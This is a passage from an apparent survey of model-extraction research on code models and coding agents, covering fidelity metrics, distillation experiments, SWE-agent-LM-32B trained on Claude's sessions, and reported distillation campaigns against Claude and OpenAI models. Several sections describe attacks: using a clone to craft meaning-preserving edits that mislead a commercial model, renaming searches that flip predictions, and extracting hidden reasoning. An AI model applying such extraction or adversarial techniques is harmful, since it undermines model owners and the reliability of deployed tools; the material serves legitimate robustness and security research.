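The first row undermines the BLEU results. If programmers prefer GPT-3.5's summaries to the references by four to one, a clone that scores higher than its victim because it writes more like the references may be producing summaries that people like less than the victim's.

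The clone in the second row had 350 million parameters and was trained on the full set of summaries. Programmers rated it almost as highly as GPT-3.5, and the differences in accuracy, completeness and concision were not statistically significant. When five other programmers judged 150 of the same methods, they preferred GPT-3.5 by 56% to 43%. Only 59% of their answers agreed with those of the first group, and chance alone would give about 49%, so choosing between two such similar models was largely a matter of taste.

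The last row comes closest to a comparison with the control model. Both models learned from the same 170,000 methods, one with GPT-3.5's summaries and the other with the dataset's human-written summaries. The human-written summaries came from the same source as the test set, so the second model is both a control and a reference-trained model. The model trained on GPT-3.5's summaries won by about three to one. In Li and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the CodeT5 clone was 3% ahead of the control and 6% behind the reference-trained model.

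None of the programmers' separate ratings of these two models differed significantly, so the result is less clear than their preference suggests. The average completeness rating even favours the model trained on human-written summaries, although the paper's text states the opposite. The two experiments also used different programming languages, starting models and amounts of data. Still, the choice of measure could change the ranking of tasks. The victim's answers seem to help less with summarisation than with the other tasks when the measure is overlap with human-written summaries, but they may help a lot when the measure is programmers' preference.

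In the later *Context-aware Code Summary Generation*, Su, Bansal and colleagues (2024) aimed to go beyond copying and produce summaries that explain why a method exists, which requires information about the code that calls it. They trained a 350-million-parameter model on summaries of 170,000 Java methods generated by Google's Gemini, then on 236 summaries written by programmers who had studied whole projects. They report that the model outperformed both Gemini and GPT-4 on this task. Its lead over Gemini was small, and the second stage of training was meant to bring it closer to the human examples, so the result is weak evidence of how well it copied Gemini.

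### A measure of fidelity for one task

Unlike Li and colleagues, Su and McMillan also measured fidelity, by scoring their clones' summaries against those of the victim, GPT-3.5. The table gives the results in METEOR, an overlap metric that gives partial credit for similar words. Higher scores mean the clone's summaries were closer to GPT-3.5's.

| Training summaries | 38 million parameters | 110 million | 350 million | 15.5 billion |
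|---|---|---|---|---|
| 170,000 | 33.88 | 36.71 | 40.73 | 44.80 |
| 620,000 | 28.29 | 33.98 | 41.57 | 45.59 |
| 1.25 million | 30.19 | 35.58 | 42.63 | 46.38 |
| 2.15 million | 32.11 | 37.18 | 44.77 | not trained |

Training the 350-million-parameter model on nearly 13 times as much data raised its score by 4 points. A model 44 times as large achieved the same gain without extra data, but training took 28 hours instead of one. The smallest model did no better with any larger dataset than with the smallest one. The researchers suggest that such a small model may pick up trivial features when given more data than it can absorb.

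Pretraining mattered more than the amount of data or the number of parameters within this range. A model trained from random weights on all 2.15 million summaries scored 25.38, well below what the smallest pretrained model scored with 170,000 summaries. This agrees with Gudibande and colleagues' finding that a better starting model helps more than additional imitation data.

The scores rise with fidelity, but they don't show how close the best clone came to the score a perfect copy would get. That score would be below 100, because GPT-3.5 wouldn't always write the same summary twice. A second set of GPT-3.5 summaries for the same methods would have provided a baseline, as a second ChatGPT answer did for Gudibande and colleagues. Without one, the top score of 46.38 could mean that the clone is nearly as similar to GPT-3.5 as GPT-3.5 is to itself, or much less similar.

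### Repair, and what newer models change

Adding repair to the comparison would require a measure other than BLEU. Lu and colleagues tested models on short Java functions with known bugs, and again included a baseline that returns the input unchanged. This baseline scored 78.06 BLEU, while a trained CodeBERT model scored 77.42 and produced the exact fix for 16.4% of the functions. On functions of 51 to 100 tokens, the baseline scored 90.91 and CodeBERT scored 91.07, producing the exact fix for 5.2%. The victim, clone and control could therefore all score close to 80 or 90 BLEU whether or not they had learned to fix anything.

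Exact matches are more informative but too strict, since a bug often has several correct fixes. Running tests would be better. Chen and colleagues collected working repairs from ChatGPT and checked them with tests, but used the repairs to train a student model to write new functions, so their scores belong under synthesis.

Newer studies have changed the results most for synthesis, where researchers now run the generated code. Ahmad and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter student reached 94% of DeepSeek-R1's score on LiveCodeBench. That is close to the 90% that the CodeT5 clone of text-davinci-003 reached, but the problems were much harder and the score measured whether the programs worked. Ficek and colleagues' smaller model reached 102% of its teacher's score on LiveCodeBench Pro. Synthesis no longer looks like the task where a clone necessarily falls short of its victim, although these students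 trained on at least hundreds of thousands of examples, compared with 2,000 answers in the earlier experiment.

Neither study covers translation or summarisation, so they can't change the ranking of tasks. In *On the Compression of Language Models for Code*, d'Aloisio, Traini and colleagues applied distillation and two other compression methods to CodeBERT on summarisation, code search and defect prediction, and found that the effects varied greatly by task and method. However, CodeBERT is a public model whose weights they had, and summarisation is the only task their study shares with Li and colleagues'.

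Translation now has better benchmarks than CodeXGLUE. *CodeTransOcean* covers 45 programming languages and includes more than 200,000 unit tests. Jiao and colleagues built a smaller benchmark, also with unit tests, that separates simple substitutions from translations that need a different library or algorithm. A clone that mainly learned CodeXGLUE's style should do well on the substitutions and poorly on the rest.

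For summarisation, a stronger victim may not improve the clone's BLEU score. *TREAT* (2025) used GPT-4o to judge summaries of code in ten programming languages, and the scores ranged from 71.2% for GPT-3.5-turbo to 98.4% for GPT-5. The paper describes the large models' summaries as more complete and better in style than the programmers' own comments. The scores should be read with some caution, because language-model judges tend to favour longer answers, and GPT-4o rated GPT-4.1 (80.2%) below the older GPT-4-turbo (90.0%). But if the victims' summaries are now much better than the human-written references used to calculate BLEU, a clone that copied GPT-5 closely could lose points for every useful detail missing from the reference.

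## Classification tasks and behaviour under small code changes

Fidelity is easier to measure when the output is a label. If two models judge whether C functions are vulnerable, counting how often they agree requires no overlap metric, unit tests or reference answers.

Binary classification also avoids an ambiguity in pass/fail agreement, where two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. With only two labels, two models that both mislabel a function have made the same mistake, and when they disagree, exactly one of them is right.

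Agreement is most informative on hard tasks, because two very accurate models must agree on most inputs. CodeBERT and similar models score at least 96% on BigCloneBench, where the task is to decide whether two pieces of Java do the same job. They score only about 60% to 65% on Devign, where the task is to decide whether a C function contains a vulnerability or other defect, so two models can disagree on far more of its examples.

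### Agreement with and without a teacher

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Knowledge Distillation for Code Understanding Tasks*, compared distilled students with control models, a baseline most copying studies lack. They used two teachers, the code model UniXcoder (126 million parameters) and the general-purpose ModernBERT (150 million). None of the eight students was pretrained. Five were Transformers, the design behind most current language models, with 0.6, 1.5, 7, 30 and 124 million parameters, and three were recurrent networks, an older design, with 1.5, 7 and 30 million. The tasks were Devign, BigCloneBench and exception classification, in which the model chooses which of 20 exception types is missing from a piece of Python code.

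The 7-million-parameter Transformer reached 91% of UniXcoder's average score with under 6% of its parameters. But the control, trained on the dataset's own labels without a teacher, reached almost 90%, so most of the apparent success at copying was ordinary learning from the same data.

Wang and colleagues also counted how often each student gave the same answer as UniXcoder. Combining those counts with the accuracy figures shows how often student and teacher made the same mistake. The table covers three of the Transformer students and gives each figure as a share of all test items.

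| Task | Student | Agreement: control | Agreement: distilled | Same mistake: control | Same mistake: distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defects | 30M | 73.4% | 75.4% | 22.9% | 23.0% |
| | 7M | 69.7% | 73.6% | 21.9% | 22.5% |
| | 1.5M | 68.8% | 71.7% | 21.7% | 22.4% |
| Exceptions | 30M | 57.1% | 59.2% | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| | 7M | 57.5% | 60.0% | 5.3% | 5.3% |
| | 1.5M | 51.7% | 53.7% | 4.6% | 5.0% |

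Distillation raised agreement by 2 to 4 points, mainly because the students gave more correct answers. Shared mistakes rose by less than one point in every row. UniXcoder was wrong on 34.8% of the defect items and 17.7% of the exception items, and a perfect copy would have repeated all of those errors. The 30-million-parameter student repeated about two thirds of the defect errors and just over a quarter of the exception errors, and the control repeated almost the same proportions.

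The counts also show how two models can have similar accuracy but often disagree. On defects, the distilled 30-million-parameter student disagreed with UniXcoder on 24.6% of items but was right in 47.8% of those cases, so its accuracy was only 1.1 points lower. On exceptions, it was right in only 9.6% of the disagreements, and its accuracy was 58% against the teacher's 82%, so it had clearly failed to learn much of what the teacher had learned.

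Size doesn't explain that failure, since the 124-million-parameter student was almost as large as UniXcoder but scored only 55% on exceptions after distillation. Wang and colleagues suggest that larger students need pretraining, which agrees with Gudibande and colleagues' evidence that the starting model matters most. The higher-scoring teacher was again the worse one to learn from, as students of every size did better on average with UniXcoder than with ModernBERT.

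### What an outsider would not have

The students in that table learned from the probability that UniXcoder gave to each label. Wang and colleagues also tested a method that matches the student's internal representations to the teacher's, and it usually raised agreement further. Someone who sees only the teacher's answers can't use either method. An answer of "vulnerable" or "safe" gives at most one bit of information per query, and doesn't show whether the teacher gave that label a probability close to 100% or close to 50%.

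All else being equal, an outsider's clone would therefore probably be less faithful than these students. But an outsider can start from a large pretrained model, whereas distillation research often aims for a very small student, so the agreement rates in this section are not an upper limit for attackers. They do show that a student can match its teacher's accuracy without matching its behaviour, even when it learns from the teacher's probabilities.

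*Standing on the Shoulders of Giants* (Khajezade, Fard and Shehata, 2026) comes closer to the attacker's position. DeepSeek-R1 compared programs in different languages and wrote out its reasoning and a verdict on whether they were clones, meaning programs that do the same job. Two small models, Phi-3-Mini and Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, learned from that text alone. Average F1, which combines the share of reported clones that are real with the share of real clones found, rose by 7 to 9 points for Phi-3 and by 23 to 27 for Qwen.

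Part of that gain came from more replies containing a usable verdict. On one set of Rust and Ruby programs, the share of Qwen's replies with a usable verdict rose from 24.3% before training to 67.7% afterwards. When Khajezade and colleagues replaced the written verdict with a small added classifier that always returns a label, distillation helped in 62% of the settings they tried with one design and 50% with another. They scored the students against the true labels, so their headline results don't show how often student and teacher agreed. Measuring agreement would also require a rule for replies that contain no verdict.

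### Four ways to compare a student with its teacher

*A Metamorphic Testing Perspective on Knowledge Distillation for Language Models of Code* (Awal, Rochan and Roy, 2025) examined fidelity in more detail. The teachers were CodeBERT, at 476 megabytes, and GraphCodeBERT, a related model that also learns how data flows through a program. Three published methods had shrunk each teacher to a student of about 3 megabytes. All three train the student on the teacher's probabilities and differ mainly in how they choose the student's design. Compressor looks for the most computing capacity within a size limit, AVATAR balances size, speed, energy use and accuracy, and MORPH also considers stability when names in the code change.

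| Accuracy of | Clones, CodeBERT | Clones, GraphCodeBERT | Vulnerabilities, CodeBERT | Vulnerabilities, GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The teacher | 96.7% | 96.5% | 61.7% | 60.8% |
| MORPH's student | 95.7% | 96.3% | 59.4% | 59.7% |
| AVATAR's student | 93.1% | 93.6% | 60.6% | 59.3% |
| Compressor's student | 95.5% | 93.9% | 59.2% | 60.3% |

The students look like good copies when judged by accuracy alone. Awal and colleagues then applied MetaCompress, their framework for comparing student and teacher outputs on the same inputs. It draws on metamorphic testing, which checks whether outputs are related in expected ways when the correct output for each input isn't known in advance. MetaCompress checks four such relations.

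**Same label.** The student should choose the label that the teacher chose. The violation rate is the share of inputs on which it doesn't.

**Similar probabilities.** The student should also be about as sure as the teacher. Awal and colleagues measure the difference with Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln [P(i) / Q(i)], summed over the labels i

P(i) is the teacher's probability for a label and Q(i) is the student's. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it becomes large when the student gives a low probability to something the teacher considers likely. In one of their examples, both models labelled a function vulnerable, but the teacher gave that label 99% and the student only 51%:

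0.01 × ln(0.01/0.49) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.51) ≈ 0.62

In another example, the teacher assigned "vulnerable" a probability of 93% and the student assigned it 12%, a divergence of 1.73. A divergence above 0.5 counts as a violation, so both examples are violations.

The **same confident answers** relation applies only where the teacher gives a label at least 90% confidence. The student must choose the same label, also with at least 90% confidence.

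Awal and colleagues group inputs by the teacher's confidence, compare the teacher's and student's accuracy within each group, and average the differences. They call this calibration alignment, but the formula doesn't use the student's confidence, so it can't show whether the student is overconfident. It also depends on the true labels, and the two models could be equally accurate in every group while making different mistakes.

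| Relation | Clone detection | Vulnerability detection |
|---|---|---|
| Same label: violations | 3–7% | 29–36% |
| Similar probabilities: violations | 3–19% | 0–31% |
| Same confident answers: violations | 3–4% | 43–62% |
| Accuracy within bands: average difference | 0.2–6.3 points | 1.6–13.6 points |

The paper's figure of up to 62% discrepancies comes from one student, AVATAR's copy of GraphCodeBERT, on the relation about confident answers. It can include cases where the student gave the same label as the teacher, because choosing that label with 85% confidence would also count as a violation. CodeBERT has no figure there because it never reached even 80% confidence on vulnerability detection.

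CodeBERT's lack of confidence also explains why AVATAR's copy of it disagreed with its teacher on 29% of labels but had no violations on similar probabilities. If the teacher gives "vulnerable" a probability of 52% and the student gives it 48%, their labels differ although the divergence is only about 0.003. Some of the disagreement on this task may therefore come from near-ties that a tiny change in either model would reverse.

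The label disagreements are still large compared with the differences in accuracy. AVATAR's copy of GraphCodeBERT disagreed with its teacher on 36% of the functions but was only 1.5 points less accurate. Only the teacher was right on about 19% of all functions, and only the student was right on about 17%.

Awal and colleagues did not train control models, so their agreement rates don't show how much the students gained from their teachers. Results from Wang and colleagues suggest the students may have gained little. Their controls agreed with UniXcoder on 67% to 73% of Devign functions without learning anything from it, while the distilled students in MetaCompress agreed with their own teachers on 64% to 71%. The comparison is rough because the teachers differ and Awal and colleagues used half of the training data for the teacher and the other half for distillation.

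### Changing names without changing behaviour

Agreement on an ordinary test set measures how similarly two models behave on typical code. Fidelity can be much worse on unusual inputs, as Jagielski and colleagues found with altered images. The equivalent for code is an edit that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged. The simplest such edit renames a variable or function. The correct label stays the same, so a model that changes its answer must be wrong either before or after the edit.

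In *Metamorphic-Based Many-Objective Distillation of LLMs for Code-related Tasks*, Panichella (2025) tested student models on code in which functions and their inputs had new names that a programmer might plausibly have chosen. ChatGPT created these names by using synonyms or spelling out abbreviations. For example, `qemu_spice_display_init_common` became `initialize_spice_display_common` and its input `ssd` became `display`. Each test item had one edited version, and Panichella counted "prediction flips", the items on which a model gave different answers to the two versions.

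| Task | Model | Items | Flips: teacher | Flips: AVATAR | Flips: MORPH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone detection | CodeBERT | 4,000 | 32 | 172 | 34.5 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 4,000 | 45 | 115 | 53 |
| Vulnerability detection | CodeBERT | 2,732 | 406 | 449 | 326 |
| | GraphCodeBERT | 2,732 | 399 | 438 | 284 |

The AVATAR figures come from students its creators published, and the MORPH figures are medians over repeated runs. The paper, presented at the software engineering conference ICSE 2025, describes compressed models as four times less robust than the originals and reports a 440% increase in flips. Both claims are based on the first row. When Panichella trained new AVATAR students from CodeBERT, the median was 129.5 flips, about four times the teacher's 32. On vulnerability detection the increase was only about 10%, partly because the teachers already changed their answers on about 15%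 of the functions.

MORPH, Panichella's attempt to fix the problem, adds renamed code to the training data and favours student designs that produce few flips. *Beyond FLOPs* (2026), a later study of energy use in distillation, calls it the state of the art. On clone detection, MORPH's students were nearly as stable as the teachers, and on vulnerability detection they had 20% to 29% fewer flips than the ordinary teachers. Most of that advantage probably comes from the renamed code, because teachers that also trained on it had even fewer flips (245 and 214).

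MORPH doesn't query the teacher on the renamed code. It reuses the teacher's answer for the original code, although renaming changed that answer for about one function in seven on the vulnerability test. Training this way removes instabilities that a faithful copy would reproduce, so a student that ends up more stable than its teacher is a better tool but a less faithful copy.

Awal and colleagues used a harsher test of the same ability. Their three attack methods also rename variables and functions, but try many names and use the model's responses to find one that changes its answer. The researchers counted how many of each model's correct answers the attacks overturned. The abstract reports a loss up to 285% greater for students than for teachers. In the worst case described in the text, AVATAR's copy of CodeBERT on clone detection, the student's loss was about three times the teacher's.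 A loss 285% greater would be nearly four times the teacher's, so the student's loss was probably 285% of the teacher's.

In most settings, the attacks did more damage to the students than to their teachers, but the gaps were small for GraphCodeBERT and for vulnerability detection. In three cases on clone detection, a student withstood an attack better than its teacher. For vulnerability detection with GraphCodeBERT as the teacher, MORPH's students did worse than AVATAR's against all three attacks, although they had far fewer flips in Panichella's test. Awal and colleagues point out that Panichella's test uses one edited version of the code, whereas an attack keeps searching for a version that changes the model's prediction. Stability under a typical renaming is therefore weak evidence that a model will withstand the worst one.

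### Weaknesses the clone shares and weaknesses it adds

These experiments measure how fragile each model is, but not whether the same edits mislead both. Li and colleagues tested that more directly on summarisation, with the commercial model text-davinci-003 as the victim. They used their clone to find small edits that kept a program's meaning but led to a wrong summary, then gave the edited programs to the victim. Each method in the comparison supplied at most 90 candidates. The researchers sent each candidate to the victim three times, because its answers vary, and judged the summaries by hand.

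| Source of the edited programs | Misled the victim every time | Misled it only sometimes |
|---|---|---|
| The clone | 9.5% | 4.78% |
| CodeAttack | 1.11% | 4.44% |
| Radar | 0% | 1.47% |
| CCTest | 0% | 1.13% |

The three earlier methods did not use a copy of the victim. CodeAttack's results are also less comparable, because its edits can change what a program does and leave nearly a third of programs unable to compile.

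The result is good evidence that a clone can help to find a victim's weaknesses, but it rests on very few cases. With at most 90 candidates, 9.5% is no more than eight or nine programs, and 1.11% is a single one. It also doesn't prove that the clone inherited those weaknesses from the victim. Models that learn the same task share many mistakes, as the controls of Wang and colleagues did, so a control model trained on the same programs with human-written summaries might have found just as many. Li and colleagues used such a control to compare summarisation scores but don't report using it here.

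Most of the clone's weaknesses did not carry over to the victim. Every candidate from the clone had misled the clone, but about 86% never misled the victim in three attempts. This may be partly because the victim was about 800 times larger, and a small model can fail on code that a large one handles easily.

Panichella's counts also limit how much the student's changed answers could overlap with the teacher's. On the renamed clone-detection items, the CodeBERT teacher changed its answer on 32 and the AVATAR student on 172. The teacher could therefore share at most 32 of the student's changes (19%), and at least 140 were new. The vulnerability-detection totals of 406 and 449 don't show how much the changes overlap, since they could involve almost the same functions or entirely different ones.

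A student acquires weaknesses of its own because its training data determines its behaviour only on the inputs in that data. If every training example has its original names, many different students can fit the teacher's answers equally well and still respond differently when the names change. *Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (2026) likewise identifies the choice of training data and the optimisation procedure as important influences on how closely a student agrees with its teacher. MORPH's results fit this explanation. On vulnerability detection, the median student copied from CodeBERT had 405 flips when trained without renamed code and 326 when trained with it, compared with the teacher's 406.

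The clone is therefore more useful for suggesting weaknesses in the victim than for ruling them out. An edit that misleads the clone is worth checking on the victim, although it will usually be harmless there. The victim may still be misled by edits that the clone handles correctly. On vulnerability detection, MORPH's copy of GraphCodeBERT changed its answer on 284 functions and its teacher did so on 399, so testing only the copy would have missed at least 115 of the teacher's changes.

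## Coding agents: copying from recorded work sessions

A coding agent's output is a trajectory, which records each action the agent takes and its result. Actions include searching a project, editing a file and running a test. To copy an agent, someone trains a student model on the agent's trajectories.

Suppose a user reports that a calendar program treats 1900 as a leap year. One agent reads the function, writes a script that reproduces the error, corrects the line and runs the script again. Another agent makes the same correction straight away and submits it. The two final versions are identical, so they get a perfect overlap score and pass the same tests, although the agents worked differently. Comparing the sessions line by line doesn't help much either, because the agents soon receive different inputs.

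The training objective hardly changes, except that the student now predicts the teacher's text from everything that has happened so far:

L(θ) = −Σₜ log P(aₜ | task, a₁, o₁, …, aₜ₋₁, oₜ₋₁; θ)

Here aₜ is what the teacher wrote at step t, usually a short thought followed by an action, and oₜ is the result of that action. The sum normally leaves out the tokens in oₜ, because the computer will supply them when the student works on its own.

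Small errors matter more in long sessions. If a student chose an acceptable action 98% of the time and could never recover from a bad one, it would complete 60% of 25-step sessions but only 22% of 75-step sessions. Real agents do recover, often because a failing test reveals the mistake, so these figures are too low, but longer sessions are still harder to complete. The copier also gets only one result per session, which is whether the final code passes its tests. This doesn't show which steps helped, and a successful session may contain many useless ones.

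### How SWE-agent-LM-32B learned from Claude

In *SWE-smith*, Yang, Lieret and colleagues (2025) trained SWE-agent-LM-32B on the work sessions of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They first needed thousands of tasks with tests, which they created by introducing bugs into 128 working Python projects. They did this in several ways, including asking a language model to rewrite functions, altering the code automatically and undoing past changes. They kept a bug only if it made at least one previously passing test fail. This gave them 50,137 tasks for $1,360.

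They then collected the training data as follows:

1. Give Claude a bug report, written by a language model, inside SWE-agent, a program that lets a model edit files and run commands.
2. Record the session, stopping it after 75 steps or $2 of usage.
3. Run the tests and discard the session if the bug is still there.
4. Keep at most three sessions for any one bug.

Claude made 17,906 attempts at 8,686 bugs, and 36% succeeded. Yang and colleagues kept at most three successful sessions per bug, which reduced the total from 6,457 to 5,016. They set this limit because a bug that Claude solves repeatedly is probably easy, and too many easy sessions lowered the student's score. If every attempt had reached the $2 limit, the total cost would have been about $36,000.

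The student started from Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, a public code model. The test was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 problems that users had reported in 12 Python projects. None of the training tasks came from those projects. All the models in the table worked inside SWE-agent.

| Model | Training sessions | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, before training | 0 | 6.8% |
| The same model, taught by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 500 | 28.2% |
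| SWE-agent-LM-32B, taught mainly by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5,016 | 40.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | 58.2% |

The student closed about two thirds of the gap between its starting score and Claude's. Training on 500 sessions from weaker teachers was enough for most of that gain, so returns diminished early, as they did for single functions. The student's size also mattered, since a 7-billion-parameter student trained on about 2,000 sessions solved only 15.2% of tasks.

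In smaller experiments with the 7-billion-parameter model, variety helped more than difficulty. With the number of sessions fixed at 700, scores rose when the sessions came from more projects. Scores showed no clear trend as the training sets got harder (12.4%, 10.8%, 13.6% and 12.2%). This differs from competitive programming, where hard problems were especially valuable. The reason may be that even an easy bug in a large project requires the agent to find the right file, a skill the student lacks at first.

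Agents released in 2026 score much higher. *Immersion in the GitHub Universe* (2026) reports that its Scale-SWE agent solved 64.0% of the same benchmark, up from 22.0% for the Qwen3 model it started from. It lists 52.6% for SWE-Lego-32B, another 2026 agent, and 77.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Scale-SWE finished 23.8 points ahead of SWE-agent-LM-32B, but its starting model was already 15.2 points ahead of the one SWE-agent-LM-32B started from, so the new training data explains only part of that lead. The paper also reports distilling training data from two older task collections under identical conditions. The data from SWE-smith, which has 50,000 tasks, gave slightly worse results than the data from SWE-Gym, which has about 2,400.

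### How closely the student works like its teacher

Yang and colleagues compared the behaviour of the student, SWE-agent-LM-32B, with that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and found that the two were most alike in runs that went well. On problems that both solved, the student took 24.8 steps on average and Claude took 25.6. In runs that the student ended itself, it was right 60% of the time, compared with 63% for Claude.

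They differed much more when the student got stuck. In over a quarter of its sessions, the student repeated the same kind of command at least ten times in a row, usually to view another part of a file. Claude did this in fewer than 4% of sessions. More than half of the student's failures ended when it hit a limit on steps or cost, often before it had changed any of the project's code, while Claude rarely hit those limits. The training data may be part of the reason, since it contained only sessions in which Claude eventually succeeded, and none that began from the kind of dead end the student creates for itself.

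In one experiment, a student model picked up a working habit from its teacher. Yang and colleagues wrote bug reports in several styles for the same pool of tasks, and for each style they trained a 7-billion-parameter student on 259 of Claude's sessions. When the report included a test that failed because of the bug, Claude tended to skip writing its own script to reproduce the problem. The student trained on those sessions tried to reproduce the bug in only 127 of the 500 benchmark problems, compared with 379 for a student trained on sessions with ordinary reports. Despite this difference, the two students scored 7.3% and 7.7% respectively, well within the margin of error.

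Oderinwale (2026), in *Agent trajectories as programs*, measured such habits across ten agents, including SWE-agent-LM-32B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The method turns each session into a sequence of action types, such as reading a file, editing or running a test, and merges sequences that often occur together into larger units. Each agent then has a distribution p, which gives the share of its activity that each unit v accounts for. Entropy measures how varied that activity is:

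H(p) = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v), summed over all v

An agent that always does the same thing has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that divides its activity equally among eight units has an entropy of 3 bits. Jensen–Shannon divergence compares two agents, p and q, by asking how much more varied their combined activity is than their separate activity:

JSD(p, q) = H((p + q)/2) − ½H(p) − ½H(q)

The result is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when the agents have no units in common. The figures below are invented.

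| | Teacher | Student | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading files | 50% | 75% | 62.5% |
| Editing | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Running tests | 25% | 0% | 12.5% |
| Entropy | 1.50 bits | 0.81 bits | 1.30 bits |

The divergence is 1.30 − 0.75 − 0.41, or 0.14 bits, and the student's actions are 0.69 bits less varied than the teacher's. Unlike KL divergence, this measure gives the same value whichever agent comes first, and it stays finite when one agent never takes an action that the other takes.

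The divergence between SWE-agent-LM-32B and its teacher, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was 0.250, the lowest of any pair. It averaged 0.518 for models from the same company but different generations, and was 0.533 for a single model running in two different agent programs. The student's activity was also 0.41 bits less varied than Claude's, as if it were choosing among about a quarter fewer equally likely actions.

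Claude 3.7's most distinctive pattern was creating a file and then immediately running a test, which it did at 9.7 times the baseline rate. This was also the student's most distinctive pattern, at 6.0 times the baseline, but was not the most distinctive for any of the other eight agents. It fits Yang and colleagues' earlier observation that the student had picked up the habit of writing a script to reproduce a bug.

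These results are good evidence that the two agents work alike, but they don't show how much of the likeness came from copying. Both ran in SWE-agent, whose instructions include a short plan for fixing a bug, and any two models that follow the plan will have something in common. Agents from the same period may also have used similar versions of SWE-agent's tools. The study has no control model, and the most useful controls would be the original Qwen model in SWE-agent and the same model trained on another teacher's sessions. If the model trained on another teacher's sessions were also about 0.25 from Claude, then the student trained on Claude's sessions would have learned how to use SWE-agent and little that was specific to Claude.

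Other parts of the comparison could also have made the student look less faithful than it is. Oderinwale used 284 sessions from Claude and 498 from the student, so the two didn't work on exactly the same set of problems. The paper also lists the teacher as Claude 3.7 with extended thinking, which may not be the mode used in the sessions the student learned from.

A divergence of 0.250 is also not especially small in absolute terms. The paper gives it as 3.0 times a baseline, which puts the baseline at about 0.08. If that baseline is the divergence between two samples of one agent's sessions, the student's sessions differ from Claude's three times as much as two samples of Claude's sessions differ from each other. A classifier that guessed which agent had produced a session was right 85.7% of the time, and the student was one of the two agents it identified most reliably.

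Neither study reports how often the student and teacher solved the same problems. Claude solved 18 percentage points more of the benchmark than the student, so the two could have had the same result on at most 82% of problems. Yang and colleagues must have known which problems both models solved, because they compared the number of steps each took on them.

### Whether closer imitation would help

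Oderinwale suggests that imitating the teacher's procedure could help a student succeed. The student's successful sessions shared 20.4% of Claude's patterns, and its failed sessions shared 19.3%. This is very weak support, because the gap is about one percentage point, comes from a single pair of models and was not tested for statistical significance.

The paper also reports that the student's actions were less varied when it succeeded. But successful sessions tend to be shorter, which leaves room for fewer kinds of action. Easy bugs could produce both results, because they often need only a standard routine that any competent agent would follow. The student would then resemble Claude and succeed because the bug was easy, and the resemblance would not have caused the success.

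The student differs from Claude most clearly in getting stuck in loops, which predict failure. When it issued ten similar commands in a row, it had an 89% chance of failing. But when Yang and colleagues reduced the repetition with simple changes to SWE-agent, the student didn't appear to solve more problems. It may loop because it can't locate the bug, and reducing repetition wouldn't help it do so.

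It's still plausible that some kinds of imitation help, since training on Claude's sessions raised the score from 6.8% to 40.2%. Imitating the recorded reasoning may be one of them, since deleting it nearly halved the student's score in the *SERA* study. A fairer test of Oderinwale's suggestion would be to run the student many times on each problem and compare its successful and failed attempts at that problem, so that difficulty could not explain any difference between them. Even a perfect copy of Claude 3.7 Sonnet would solve only 58.2% of the problems.

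### Reports of large-scale copying

Companies can collect far more sessions than researchers can. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to train their own models. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, extends the accusation to seven companies. The table gives the number of exchanges in each report and the coding-related abilities that Anthropic says the companies wanted.

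| Company | February report | September report | Abilities related to coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million, May to July | Software engineering, low-level "kernel" code, long agent tasks |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million, May to July | Coding, data analysis, tool use, operating a computer |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | Agentic coding, tool use and coordination |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days | Sessions from users of coding agents |
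| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million in 17 days | Cybersecurity challenges |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days | Coding sessions from its own users |
| SenseTime | – | No count | None specified |

All the counts are minimums and cover periods of different lengths, so they don't rank the companies by effort. The February report says that each of the three campaigns targeted coding, but its list for DeepSeek mentions only reasoning, grading answers and rewording politically sensitive ones. The evidence on coding is more specific for MiniMax and Moonshot. Anthropic also says that MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release.

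Some of the alleged methods resemble Yang and colleagues' procedure, but with real work instead of invented bugs. According to the September report, Xiaomi took coding sessions from users of its own models, replayed them through Claude, and then had Claude reconstruct the software environments the developers had been working in. A company that can rebuild an environment may also be able to run tests in it to check whether a session ended in working code.

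Comparing these exchange counts with published experiments requires converting them to sessions. Claude took about 29 steps to solve a typical SWE-bench problem, so the 5,016 sessions used to train SWE-agent-LM-32B contain roughly 146,000 steps. If each step counts as one exchange, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would equal about 450,000 sessions of that length, or about 90 times as many as SWE-agent-LM-32B used. The true figure is probably lower, because many exchanges may have been single questions.

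Not every exchange produced a training example. Anthropic reports that Zhipu used Claude mostly to clean up data it had already collected, but also to judge other models' answers and write tasks. Alibaba allegedly also used Claude to help build its training systems. Such help could improve a model without making it behave more like Claude.

The NSA, CISA and FBI advisory of September 2026 names StepFun and five companies that were also on Anthropic's list. According to the advisory, the six have been extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024. It lists software engineering among the targets of Moonshot, Alibaba and MiniMax, and says StepFun sought coding and agent abilities for its Step 4 model. For DeepSeek, it lists "agentic functions" but nothing specific to coding.

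Later that month, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* described an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning. Such reasoning could help a copier train a student model for coding and other subjects, though OpenAI does not single out coding as the target. *OpenAI reveals 'novel' encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the company counted 16,000 suspicious prompts over two days in July and linked a core group of the activity to people working for Moonshot. OpenAI gave no technical evidence for that link, citing security.

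### The dispute over how much copying explains

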